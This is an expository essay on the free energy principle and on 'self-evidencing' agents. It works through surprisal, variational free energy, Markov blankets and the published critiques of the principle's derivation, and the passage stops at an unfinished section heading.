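# Self-evidencing agents: generative models that predict their own agent's existence, and what this does to truth and desirability

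## Background: prediction, surprise and action in the free energy principle

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how things that persist, especially living things, keep themselves going. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it from the mid-2000s, first for the brain and later for organisms in general. According to the principle, an organism carries or embodies a probabilistic model of the sensations it will meet, and perception and action both work to keep the model and the sensations in agreement. The core of the principle takes only a few definitions and a line of algebra, although even its proponents acknowledge its reputation for difficulty.

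### Models, surprisal and boundaries

A generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations and their hidden causes, P(s, o), which gives a probability to every pairing of a hidden state s with an observation o. It is the product of a prior, P(s), the probability of each hidden state before any observation, and a likelihood, P(o | s), the probability of each observation given the hidden state. Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022) use a cat as their example in *Free energy*, a guide for philosophers. The cat's owner has recorded how often it is in each room and what sound it makes there: 40% of the time it is in the kitchen and meowing, 20% in the kitchen and purring, 10% in the bedroom and meowing, and 30% in the bedroom and purring. Those four numbers are a complete generative model. If the owner is in the living room and hears a meow, they can use the model to calculate that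 the probability that the cat is in the kitchen is four fifths.

The generative process is the actual workings of the world that produce the observations, whatever the model contains. The cat may have changed its habits since the tally, or it may spend time in a cupboard for which the table has no row. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* that the hidden states in an agent's model need not correspond to anything outside it. There is some dispute about how closely the model must match the process. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) requires only that the model capture whatever affects the agent's ability to realise its preferences, a much weaker condition than accuracy in every respect.

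Surprisal measures how improbable an observation is under a stated distribution. It is the negative logarithm of the observation's probability, -ln P(o), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. An observation that was certain to occur has a surprisal of zero, one with an even chance has 0.69 nats, and surprisal increases without limit as the probability approaches zero. An observation can have high surprisal without anyone feeling surprised. The probability P(o) that a model gives to the observations is also called model evidence, so higher evidence means lower surprisal.

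Surprisal depends on the distribution used to calculate it. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* (Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2016) uses body temperature as an example. For a human, 37°C has low surprisal and 10°C very high surprisal, while the figures for a lizard would be quite different. The distribution in each case describes the conditions under which that kind of body stays viable. The organism has no direct access to this distribution and relies on its own model, which can be wrong. If it regulates its temperature towards 38°C when its body needs 37°C, its temperature may match the model's prediction and still be wrong for the body.

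Predictions and signals are also weighted by their precision, which is the inverse of a distribution's variance. Suppose an organism predicts a temperature of 37°C with a precision of 4, and its senses report 39°C with a precision of 1. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the best combined estimate is the precision-weighted average, 37.4°C. If the two precisions were swapped, the estimate would be 38.6°C. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, liken the effect in the brain to a volume control on the signal for a mismatch between prediction and sensation. If the volume is low enough, a prediction can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence.

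All this assumes that a system has an inside and an outside. A Markov blanket is the set of states that, once known, makes the states inside a system statistically independent of those outside. The term comes from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic networks. Writers on the free energy principle have adapted it, dividing the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Da Costa and colleagues give the skin as an example of a human being's blanket. For a bacterium, they count the cell membrane as the sensory part and filaments within the cell as the active part. However, a blanket is a pattern of statistical dependence, and a physical wall is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

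### Free energy, with a worked example

An organism that receives an observation has to work backwards to its cause. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, the posterior P(s | o), meaning the probability of each hidden state in the light of the observation:

P(s | o) = P(o | s) P(s) / P(o)

The trouble lies in the denominator. To obtain P(o) one must add up P(s, o) over every hidden state that could have produced the observation. With a cat and two rooms that takes a moment, but a flash of red could come from a jacket, a car or a traffic light, each at any distance and in any light, and Constant, Clark and Friston (2021), in *Representation Wars*, regard the sum as intractable for a brain. Statisticians met the same obstacle and found a way round it. They start with a provisional distribution over hidden states, Q(s), and adjust it step by step so as to lower a quantity that they can compute.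 That quantity is variational free energy:

F = KL[Q(s) || P(s | o)] - ln P(o)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Here it measures how far the organism's current beliefs are from the beliefs that Bayes' rule would give. The remaining term, -ln P(o), is the surprisal of the observation. Since F is the sum of these two terms and the divergence is never negative, F is an upper bound on surprisal.

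The two terms on the right combine into F = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s, o)], where the sum runs over hidden states. This form contains only the organism's beliefs and its generative model, so the organism can lower the bound without knowing the surprisal. It also doesn't have to compute the two terms separately, which looks impossible because one contains the posterior and the other contains P(o), the sum that caused the trouble. The word "energy" comes from physics, where the method began, and doesn't refer to physical energy here.

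For example, an animal's model might have one hidden state, warm or cold, and one kind of observation, whether the animal is shivering. Cold is unusual, with P(cold) = 0.1. Shivering is likely in the cold, P(shiver | cold) = 0.8, and rare in the warm, P(shiver | warm) = 0.05. If the animal shivers, the probability of that observation under the model is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125, so its surprisal is 2.08 nats. The probability of cold given shivering is 0.08 / 0.125 = 0.64 by Bayes' rule. Three beliefs the animal might adopt compare as follows.

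| Belief that it is cold, Q(cold) | Divergence from posterior | Surprisal | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (the prior, unrevised) | 0.64 | 2.08 | 2.72 |
| 0.64 (the posterior) | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 1.00 (certainty) | 0.45 | 2.08 | 2.53 |

(The divergence in the top row matches the posterior probability only by coincidence.) Free energy is higher if the animal ignores the shiver, and also if it jumps to certainty. The lowest free energy it can reach by revising its beliefs is 2.08 nats. Surprisal is the same in every row because the animal's beliefs about the temperature don't affect how probable a shiver was under its model. Perception can therefore only tighten the bound on surprisal, not lower surprisal itself.

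To lower its free energy below 2.08 nats, the animal has to act to change what it observes. Suppose it moves into the sun and stops shivering. Not shivering has a probability of 0.875 under the model, so its surprisal is 0.13 nats, and free energy falls to the same value once the animal updates its beliefs. (This calculation uses the same prior for each observation; a model that kept track of time would carry the previous belief forward.) A drug that only relaxed the muscles would lower free energy just as much, because the toy model includes no observation besides shivering. A model that also included skin temperature could distinguish the drugged animal from the warm one.

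Changing the model can also reduce surprisal. Friston and Parr distinguish inference, which estimates the present hidden state, from learning, which alters the parameters that link states to observations. If the animal came to treat cold as normal, with P(cold) = 0.9, a shiver would have a probability of 0.725 and a surprisal of only 0.32 nats, but the animal would be just as cold. Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate this danger with a person whose temperature is 39.8°C and whose expectations simply shift to fit it. Such a person would not live long. They hold that only action reduces surprisal, in the sense that changing expectations does not reduce surprisal measured against the conditions the body needs. This claim is sound as long as the distribution stays fixed.

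Mann and colleagues observe that adding any non-negative quantity to surprisal gives an upper bound on it, so being an upper bound is not enough to show that free energy is the quantity organisms minimise. They also doubt the usual argument that organisms use free energy because surprisal is intractable. That argument assumes that organisms have models too large or too continuous for direct calculation, and they find no clear argument for this assumption. The algebra shows that an organism could use free energy, but evidence is needed to establish whether any organism does.

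### A principle, a theory of the brain and an account of behaviour

Writers often confuse the free energy principle, predictive coding and active inference, and their history helps explain why. Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, recount that the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz thought signals from the eye could differ only in hue, intensity and position on the retina. Yet people see depth, and objects that keep their size and colour, so he concluded that the brain unconsciously infers the causes of its sensations. Helmholtz also introduced a free energy into thermodynamics, but Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*, note that he never connected the two ideas. Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-workers did so in the 1990s with the Helmholtz machine, a neural network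 that learned to explain its inputs by minimising variational free energy.

Predictive coding originated separately in 1955 as a technique for compressing data. Neuroscientists applied it to the retina in the 1980s and to the visual cortex in the 1990s. In the early 2000s Friston argued that a predictive coding network could perform the kind of approximate inference that free energy makes possible. According to Mann and colleagues, by 2006 he was proposing that minimising free energy is almost everything the brain does, and by 2012 that it is almost everything any biological system does. Models of the visual cortex supported the early proposals, but the later one rests on a mathematical argument about anything that manages to survive, so success in modelling the cortex does little to establish it.

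Predictive coding is a theory of neural signalling in which higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower areas, which send back only the part of their input that the predictions missed. Recordings from neurons can provide evidence against it. The free energy principle is much broader. It holds that anything that persists as a distinct system can be described as minimising variational free energy, so it applies to a bacterium, which has no neurons, as much as to a person. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which is not a guide to throwing a ball but can be used to simulate a particular throw. They do not regard the principle as falsifiable in its mathematical form, but they do regard a specific generative model for a specific creature as a theory that can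 be falsified.

Active inference explains behaviour by treating perception and action as two ways of lowering free energy; perception changes beliefs to fit sensations, while action changes sensations to fit beliefs. Da Costa and colleagues use the name for both a general principle and a process theory, a hypothesis about the computations by which a brain might carry out the principle. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, call it a process theory without qualification. Active inference does not depend on predictive coding. The scheme that Da Costa and colleagues derive for choices among discrete options also computes prediction errors, but of a different kind and from a different sort of generative model. Bruineberg and colleagues accordingly object when the philosopher Jakob Hohwy equates the minimisation of prediction error with the free energy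 principle.

The shivering animal moved somewhere warm because its model made cold improbable and it acted to avoid improbable observations. Da Costa and colleagues build this into their agents in general as an optimism bias, which means that the model gives preferred sensations a higher probability. But if a model makes the agent's survival probable, it predicts what is good for the agent, and it is no longer obvious whether its probabilities describe what the agent expects or what it wants.

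## What self-evidencing means

Writers on the free energy principle call such an agent self-evidencing. Roughly, the agent's model explains its observations, and those observations then count as evidence for the model. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where it applied to explanations rather than agents.

### From explanations to agents

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), the philosopher Carl Hempel calls an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is the only evidence, or an indispensable part of the only evidence, for one of its premises. One of his examples comes from John Dewey, who was washing dishes when he took glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew for a while and then shrank back inside. Dewey's explanation was that each tumbler had trapped cool air, which expanded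 as the hot glass warmed it and contracted as the glass cooled. This requires a film of soap between the rim and the plate, and practically the only evidence for the film is that bubbles emerged.

His other main example is the dark lines in a star's spectrum. Astronomers explain them by supposing that the star's atmosphere contains elements that absorb light at those wavelengths, and the lines may be the only sign that the elements are there. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, considers this situation common in science. Inference to the best explanation means inferring the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were correct. On this view, observations support a hypothesis precisely because it would explain them.

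In *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), Jakob Hohwy applied the idea to neuroscience. He assumes that the brain does nothing except minimise the error in its predictions of sensory input, and treats this as inference to the best explanation. In an example he adapts from Lipton, you see a footprint in the snow outside your window. The best explanation is that a burglar was there, and your evidence for the burglar is the footprint itself.

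Hohwy goes further than Hempel in two ways. He moves from a single hypothesis to the whole model that generates hypotheses, so evidence for the model accumulates as it continues to explain its input. He also identifies the model with the agent, so evidence for the model is also evidence that the agent exists.

Friston had already taken the second step in his 2011 chapter *Embodied inference*, where he writes in the first person that he models himself as embodied and gathers sensory evidence for that model. *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances* quotes his slogan that an agent does not have a model of its world but is one. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* includes the body, treating it and the brain together as a "belief" about the temperature, blood glucose and so on that the organism needs to survive. In *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (Friston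 and Sobrado, 2026), an interview, Friston credits Hohwy with the term "self-evidencing" and explains that if he embodies his model of the world, then seeking evidence for the model is seeking evidence for his own existence.

*Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference* gives a useful reading of "evidence for my own existence", on which a body temperature of 37°C is better evidence for a person's continued existence than one of -5°C. The evidence is stronger the better the observations fit the conditions in which this kind of creature persists. The phrase is confusing because any sensation shows that someone exists to have it. That literal reading is less useful, since even a person who is freezing to death has plenty of such evidence.

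*The self-evidencing agent* (Hohwy, 2026) defines self-evidencing in two ways. Technically, it means maximising model evidence, P(o), by minimising free energy. Philosophically, it occurs when a model of the world exists because it explains observations, and the explained observations become evidence for the model. The second definition is more demanding. A computer program that fits a statistical model to house prices may maximise model evidence, but it will continue to exist even if the fit is poor, whereas an organism will die if its model fits badly enough.

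The technical definition also gives action a larger role than Hohwy's footprint example suggests. Hohwy writes that a model maximises its evidence by explaining away surprising input, which is imprecise if explaining away means only perception. When the shivering animal inferred that it was probably cold, it lowered its free energy but did not change the model evidence.

### Evidence, causation and action

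Self-evidencing is different from self-evidence, though the two are easy to confuse. A person can tell that a self-evident statement, such as "a triangle has three sides", is true just by understanding it, without any observation. Dewey, by contrast, would have had no reason to believe in the soap film without the bubbles.

Descartes' "I think, therefore I am" is closer to self-evidencing, and both Hohwy and Friston have adapted it. Hohwy's blog post *Prediction error minimization and embodiment* repeats the line, explaining "think" as "minimize prediction error". Friston's *I am therefore I think* (2017) reverses it, arguing that if a system exists, its internal states must encode beliefs about what is outside it, and that the only tenable belief it can hold about itself is that it exists. Self-evidencing differs from Descartes' argument in that it comes in degrees and depends on what the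 agent observes, whereas Descartes wanted certainty and could use any thought as his premise, even a mistaken one. For example, someone with a temperature of 37°C is self-evidencing better than someone with a temperature of 41°C, although both can think.

Two other related ideas concern causes rather than evidence. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief brings about the event it predicts. In self-maintenance, a process sustains the conditions it depends on, as a candle flame melts the wax that feeds it.

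The footprint is evidence of a burglar, but your belief in the burglar did not cause it. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance of a burglary, and that the chance of a visible footprint is 80% if there is a burglar and 2% if there isn't. Seeing the footprint should then raise your probability of a burglary to about 68%.

In a bank run, a rumour convinces depositors that a sound bank is insolvent, so they expect it to close and rush to withdraw their money. The bank runs out of cash and closes. The depositors' prediction comes true because they believed it, but the closure is only weak evidence that the bank was insolvent, since a run can close a sound bank too.

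Suppose a person expects to be warm, notices that they are cold and puts on a coat. The expectation led them to put on the coat, which made them warm. Their warmth supports the hypothesis that they are a creature that keeps itself warm, rather than that the day is mild, because a creature whose temperature followed the weather would still be cold.

In the coat example, unlike the bank run, the hypothesis covers the person's own behaviour. If the depositors had predicted the closure because they believed they were the kind of people who panic, the run would have been evidence for their hypothesis as well as a result of it. An action prompted by a model is also evidence for that model when the model describes the agent taking the action. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* equates valuable behaviour with accumulating evidence for such embodied models.

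In Hohwy's own example of action in the 2016 paper, someone who already suspects a burglar walks over to the window to look for a footprint. They choose which observation to make but not how it will turn out, and the snow may be untouched. A footprint they made themselves would not be evidence of a burglar. Putting on a coat is more like making the footprint than looking for one, and it produces evidence only because the hypothesis is about the person wearing the coat.

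The person in the coat can do all this without a self-image. Hohwy explains in the book that the "self" in "self-evidencing" refers first to the model, which explains an observation and gains support from it. What we ordinarily call the self is only the part of the model that represents causes of observations originating within the agent. A bacterium could therefore be self-evidencing without any self-image. In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy applies the term to all self-organising systems, conscious or not. This makes self-evidencing almost the same as self-maintenance, which opens the concept to the objection that it is trivial.

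### Is the circle vicious?

The bubbles support the claim that there was a film, and the film explains the bubbles. Hempel defends this reasoning on the grounds that an explanation takes the event for granted and accounts for it, rather than trying to establish that it happened. The reasoning would become circular if someone doubted that there had been any bubbles and Dewey replied that there must have been, because there was a film.

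Hohwy makes a similar point with hoaxers. If someone suggests that pranksters made the footprint, you can't use the burglar to rule that out, because your belief in the burglar came from the footprint. Strictly, the hoax is a rival explanation of the footprint, not a doubt about whether it is there. In the numerical example, if pranksters made a footprint 80% likely even without a burglar, the probability of a burglar would fall back to 5%, and you would need other evidence to raise it again.

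Hempel accepts that a self-evidencing explanation may have weak support, but it can also have strong support if there is enough background knowledge. For example, an established theory may imply that the dark lines occur only when certain elements are present, which makes the lines excellent evidence for those elements. A new test can also provide support. Skin cancer after heavy exposure to ultraviolet light may be the only sign that a person was unusually sensitive to radiation, but Hempel points out that someone might later find a way to test for sensitivity directly.

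Both remedies come from outside the explanation. A brain can check one sense against another, but it has nothing else to check its whole sensory input against. Hohwy accepts this and draws a sceptical conclusion about our access to the world. Hempel's defence shows that a self-evidencing brain need not be reasoning in a circle, but his remedies for weak support are not available to the brain's model as a whole.

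Hohwy relies instead on the comparison between better and worse explanations. Lipton distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were correct. For example, the explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be correct but gives almost no understanding. Lipton argues that inference to the best explanation is close to trivial if it only tells us to infer the likeliest hypothesis, because we want to know what makes a hypothesis seem likely. This objection can be raised against Hohwy's 2016 paper, because its winning hypothesis is the one with the highest posterior probability.

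The 2026 book has more to offer. Hohwy argues there that inference to the best explanation leads to the balance between accuracy and complexity that free energy minimisation involves. The balance is visible when free energy is written in another form:

F = KL[Q(s) || P(s)] - Σ Q(s) ln P(o | s)

The first term is complexity, or how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior. The second term, Σ Q(s) ln P(o | s), is accuracy, or how well those beliefs account for the observation. If the shivering animal became certain that it was cold, inaccuracy would be only 0.22 nats, but complexity would be 2.30. With a 64% belief in cold, inaccuracy is 1.22 nats and complexity is 0.86, which gives a lower total. The complexity term gives a definite meaning to simplicity, one of the explanatory virtues on Lipton's list. It is harder to see how the formula would capture others, such as describing a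 mechanism.

A remaining worry is that a model which selects its own evidence is never really tested. *Is the Bayesian brain Kuhnian or Popperian?* addresses this using Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. A brain's models make only probabilistic predictions, so one large error makes a model less probable without refuting it. But evidence can still favour a rival model. If your lawn is wet, the cause could be rain or the sprinkler, but when you see that your neighbour's lawn is wet too, rain becomes the better explanation.

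The rubber hand illusion, from the same discussion, is less reassuring. An experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand in time with the subject's own hidden hand, and the subject begins to feel the touch on the rubber one. The set-up stops the subject from looking at their real hand, which is partly why the false hypothesis persists. An agent's false model could persist in the same way if the agent's own choices kept it away from contradictory observations.

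Acting on the world can prove a model's prediction wrong, since the coat may be too thin. How strongly a success supports the model depends on what a rival model would have predicted. Suppose that in one model you keep yourself warm, and in a rival model your temperature merely follows the weather. The first gives a 90% probability to your being warm in ten minutes, and the rival gives 20%. If you put on the coat and become warm, the observation favours the first model by a factor of 4.5. But if someone has turned on the heating, both models might give 90%, and your warmth would not favour either. The first model's evidence, P(o), is 0.9 in both cases. An agent can therefore achieve very high model evidence through observations that barely test its model.

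A successful action mostly tests the agent's control over its own condition. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that active inference is incompatible with comparing perception to scientific hypothesis-testing, and the coat example helps show why. A scientist who kept adjusting the apparatus until it gave the predicted result would be guilty of misconduct, but an animal that does this with its body temperature is healthy. Making a prediction come true is a harmless way to stay warm, but it gives much weaker grounds for trusting the rest of the animal's model.

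### A method and not an empirical hypothesis

Hohwy's case for self-evidencing has changed since 2016. In his paper that year, he started from a theory of the brain, cited experimental support for it, and concluded that an evidential boundary separates the mind from the world. In his later book, he starts from what it means for a self-organising thing to exist and reaches self-evidencing through conceptual analysis and the mathematics of persistence. He calls this the "high road", as opposed to the "low road" of explaining one phenomenon after another to see how much prediction can account for.

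The early chapters use this approach to build an account of an agent that perceives, attends and acts. Hohwy then discusses the circularity worry and whether such an agent can be accurate, followed by rationality, the self, volition and value. The last main chapters deal with consciousness, wisdom and meaning in life. Hohwy aims to account for all of these with one process.

Hohwy offers self-evidencing as an a priori method, so he thinks it makes no sense to say that some organisms evolved it and others did not. Experiments bear on the process theories, and he considers the evidence for these promising but unsettled. Friston is similarly careful about what the mathematics establishes. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, he says it looks "as if" the brain is making sense of its input, because its dynamics are mathematically equivalent to inference.

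This protects self-evidencing from awkward experimental results, but it also means successful experiments can't do much to confirm it. Hohwy acknowledges that his case is only as strong as each step of the a priori argument, and that the free energy principle may not apply to every system under every description. Yet he maintains that any theory of agents that can't conform to self-evidencing will depend on some outside guarantee that agents can guide themselves. That is a strong claim to support with an a priori argument, and it requires the derivation from existence to free energy to be sound.

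## How a model comes to predict its agent's existence

In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues ask what a thing must do if it exists, whereas biologists often ask what it must do in order to exist. They argue that a thing that persists keeps returning to a limited set of states. Over time it has a stable distribution over those states, and its average motion tends to carry it towards the more probable ones. A boundary separates its inside from its outside, and the inside comes to track the outside on average. The thing then behaves as if it were gathering evidence for a generative model, which is the stable distribution itself.

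### From persistence to surprisal

An attracting set is the set of states a system ends up in, wherever it starts. A person's temperature, blood glucose and posture change all day, but they stay within a small part of what is physically possible. In *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, Friston (2019) defines a thing partly by its having such a set. The share of time the system spends in each state then settles into a fixed distribution, called its steady-state density, even though the system keeps changing state. An organism's steady state is a nonequilibrium one because it lasts only as long as energy and matter flow through the body.

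One equation is enough to show where surprisal comes in. Let x be an animal's temperature in degrees Celsius and t the time in hours:

dx = -0.5(x - 37)dt + dW

The term -0.5(x - 37) is the drift, the average rate at which the temperature changes. The term dW stands for random fluctuations, which on their own would increase the variance of the temperature by 1 every hour. The drift and the fluctuations balance when the variance reaches 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 1. In the long run, the temperature has a normal distribution with mean 37 and variance 1, so its surprisal is ½ ln(2π) + ½(x - 37)².

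| Temperature (°C) | Surprisal (nats) | Slope of surprisal | Drift (°C per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2.92 | -2 | +1.0 |
| 37 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 38 | 1.42 | +1 | -0.5 |
| 40 | 5.42 | +3 | -1.5 |

At every temperature, the drift is minus half the slope of the surprisal. The factor of one half is half the variance that the fluctuations add in an hour. So we can describe the temperature as moving downhill on its own surprisal. From 40°C, it falls on average to 38.1°C in two hours.

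The equation has a resting point, a rate of return and some noise, but no model. Water in a bath with an erratic thermostat could follow it too. The drift and the fluctuations produce the density, and the theorist then uses the density to rewrite the drift. The improbability of 40°C is therefore a result of the temperature's tendency to fall from it, not the cause. The density also doesn't show how quickly the temperature returns to 37°C. If the drift were four times as strong and the fluctuations had four times the variance, the long-run distribution would be the same, but a departure from 37°C would halve in about 21 minutes instead of 83.

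Systems with more than one variable can also circulate. Water in a draining basin moves round as well as down, and the average motion of a system at steady state splits up in a similar way:

f(x) = (Q - Γ)∇ℑ(x)

Here f is the average motion, ∇ℑ is the slope of surprisal, Γ is the strength of the fluctuations and Q is the circulation. The Γ term moves the system down the slope, while the Q term moves it around at constant surprisal, as a repeating rhythm such as breathing might. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that early accounts treated Γ and Q as constants. In general this is safe only for linear systems, in which each rate of change is a weighted sum of the departures from rest. The more recent derivation by Friston and colleagues includes a correction term for varying circulation, which largely resolves this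 objection.

### What the boundary must do

A single temperature has no inside and outside, so the example cannot illustrate the next premise, the Markov blanket. Early accounts conflated two conditions under that name. The first is that the inside and the outside never act on each other directly. The second is the statistical independence that defines a blanket. Here, the inside and the outside must be independent given only the blanket's present state.

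Biehl and colleagues prove that neither condition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four quantities, representing the outside, the sensory states, the active states and the inside. The inside and the outside do not directly influence each other, but for fixed values of the sensory and active states they still have a correlation of about 0.15, where the statistical condition requires zero. This happens because a blanket's present state does not record its past. For example, if a cold draught chilled an animal's skin an hour ago, the skin may have recovered while the animal's core is still slightly cool and the draught is still blowing a little. An observer could then learn something about the air from the core's temperature that they could not learn from the skin's.

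In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) worked out how often both conditions are met in linear systems whose parts influence each other weakly. They found exact Markov blankets only for special combinations of parameters. The derivation also requires that there be no circulation across the blanket, which in these systems means that neighbouring parts must influence each other equally. The outside would have to affect the sense organs as strongly as they affect the outside, but the sun affects a lizard's skin far more than the skin affects the sun. Biehl and colleagues add that under the strictest version of the condition, the sensory states can't directly influence the inside, so it is questionable whether they are sensory.

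In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) concede that early formulations left out a condition. They say the principle covers only blankets that arise from sparse coupling, meaning that no state is influenced by all the others. They allow circulation between an organism's internal and active states, which leaves room for the pacemakers that drive breathing, but exclude it between those states and everything else. On this view, the counterexamples do not refute the principle because they fall outside it. Aguilera and colleagues reply that it is unclear how the more permissive version connects to free energy minimisation. Narrowing the theorem protects it, but it no longer covers everything that persists, and someone would have to measure whether it covers organisms.

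### From tracking to inference

Given a blanket, the argument pairs the average state inside with the average state outside for each blanket state. Suppose that when an animal's skin is at 30°C, the air is at 15°C on average and a group of its neurons fires 10 times a second on average. When the skin is at 33°C, the averages are 24°C and 20 times a second. An observer who knew the average firing rate could then work out the likely air temperature. The derivation treats the average internal state as encoding a belief about the outside, namely the distribution of outside states that goes with the same blanket state. This works only if different blanket states go with different internal averages. If the neurons fired 20 times a second whenever the skin was above 30°C, an observer could not work out the likely air temperature from that rate.

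The intuition behind this step, given in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), is that the inside must in some sense model the outside to hold a steady state against outside disturbances. The pairing itself requires much less, since Aguilera and colleagues show that many linear systems have it, with or without a Markov blanket. Biehl and colleagues object that the belief belongs to the most likely internal state for a given blanket state, which could be calculated from the blanket alone. At any moment the neurons may be firing at a different rate, and if the blanket condition holds, their actual rate adds no information about the air beyond what the blanket provides. It is therefore unclear whether the inside or the boundary carries the belief.

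After the pairing, Friston and colleagues define the organism's belief, Q(s), as the posterior, so the organism performs inference by definition. The divergence term in free energy is then zero and free energy equals surprisal, so a system that reduces one also reduces the other. This surprisal is relative to the steady-state density. Over outside states and blanket states together, that density is a generative model, P(s, o), because it covers both hidden causes and observations.

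In 2013, Friston tried to prove, rather than assume by definition, that the belief matches the posterior. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems in which no suitable belief exists, and others in which a suitable belief can be arbitrarily far from the posterior. In their reply, Friston and colleagues argue that the size of the gap does not matter if it is the same everywhere, because adding a constant to surprisal does not change its slope.

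This preserves the description of the motion but not of the beliefs. An animal whose belief about the air temperature is always three degrees too warm, with the correct standard deviation of one degree, has a constant gap of 4.5 nats, so it would move exactly like an animal with accurate beliefs. Friston and colleagues also accept that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They claim only that a system settling into a steady state can be read as approximating approximate inference, not that it minimises variational free energy.

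For the system to look as if it is inferring, the best estimate of the outside should also change in the direction that lowers free energy. But the derivation gives the average rate at which the outside changes when the blanket is in a given state, and Aguilera and colleagues show that this generally differs from the rate at which the best estimate changes.

For example, suppose the air and skin temperatures each drift, in degrees an hour, by minus their own departure from rest plus half the other's, with equal noise. When the skin is 2 degrees above rest, the best estimate is that the air is 1 degree above. The air's average drift is -1 + 1 = 0. But the skin is cooling at 1.5 degrees an hour on average, so the best estimate of the air temperature is falling by 0.75 degrees an hour. In the approximation that Aguilera and colleagues use, the two rates agree only if there is no noise and the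 agent observes its surroundings without affecting them.

Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the criticisms are mathematically correct but denies that they are fatal. On average, a linear system settles at its resting point, so it has nothing to track, and the free energy principle reveals little of interest about it. This includes the temperature equation above, which illustrates how surprisal enters the argument but does not support the steps about inference. Sakthivadivel expects the principle to be more informative about nonlinear and chaotic systems. Aguilera and colleagues suspect that stronger and nonlinear influences will make the principle's conditions harder to meet, although they mention work on chaotic oscillators that suggests otherwise.

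### Histories instead of states

Sakthivadivel proposes to remedy this by using the probabilities of whole histories. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) develops this approach in full. A path is a system's history over some period, such as an animal's temperature curve for an afternoon. A path's surprisal depends on how far random fluctuations push the system off the course that drift alone would give, and the most probable path is the one with no such push.

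This version assumes no steady state, and it answers the objection about the blanket. The

 entire history of the skin and of the animal's actions already includes the effect of a draught an hour ago, so the core's temperature adds no information about it. If the inside and outside don't directly influence each other and their fluctuations are independent, the statistical condition is guaranteed to hold.

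Pairing inside with outside still requires assuming that different blanket histories go with different internal histories. Friston and colleagues motivate this assumption by observing that many maps between spaces of continuous paths have this property, which makes it plausible but does not establish it for any particular organism. They also stress that only the blanket is observable, so we can say only that the inside looks as if it is inferring the outside.

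The older version is still used alongside the path-based one. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) states the principle for paths, without assuming stationarity or a steady state. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review, presents the derivation from a blanket and a nonequilibrium steady state.

Dropping the steady state makes the mathematics more general but weakens the connection with survival. At a steady state, the probable states are those the system keeps returning to, whereas a probable path may lead anywhere. For example, an animal that has stopped producing heat in a room at 15°C might have a temperature that follows dx = -0.5(x - 15)dt + dW. Its most probable path, which has the lowest surprisal, falls from 37°C to 18°C in four hours. Friston and colleagues suggest that one can interpret a system's most probable paths as its preferred trajectories, but this animal's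 path leads to its death. One could consider only the paths animals take while alive, but that would again assume persistence.

### Two senses of "entail"

The claim that an agent entails a model of its own existence conflates two ideas. When Friston writes in *The Physics of 'As If'* that the dynamics inside a blanket entail a generative model, he means a mathematical relation: given the motion and the right conditions, one can write a distribution whose surprisal has the right slope. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) likewise treats the dynamical and statistical descriptions of a system as equivalent. The temperature equation has a statistical description in this sense, although it has no blanket and no beliefs.

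A further claim is that the model makes the agent's existence probable. In their reply to Biehl, Friston and colleagues put this informally by saying that anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence. This claim is about what the model predicts, and a model could predict something quite different. The density in the temperature example gives a probability of 99.7% to temperatures between 34°C and 40°C, but it has no variable for being alive. It applies only while the animal survives and goes on regulating its temperature, and it does not specify how probable its survival is.

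Suppose the animal dies if it ever reaches 42°C. With these numbers, the fluctuations will eventually take it there, after about 32 years on average. From then on it stays dead, so the true long-run distribution puts all its probability on death. A model derived from that distribution would predict that its agent does not exist. Friston and colleagues require the density to be steady only over a particular timescale, which for this animal might be a few weeks. That restriction is reasonable, but it leads the model to predict survival by leaving out the period in which the animal dies.

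A model can also represent the agent more directly. Friston and colleagues describe what they call strange particles, systems whose active states affect their internal states only through their sensory states. A rough example is a person who learns where their arm has gone by seeing and feeling it. The arm's movement is then one of the hidden causes of the person's sensations, so their beliefs have to cover their own actions as well as the rest of the world. The model now includes the agent, but it could still make a fatal action probable. Whether it makes survival probable depends on where its probabilities come from.

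### Who chooses the model?

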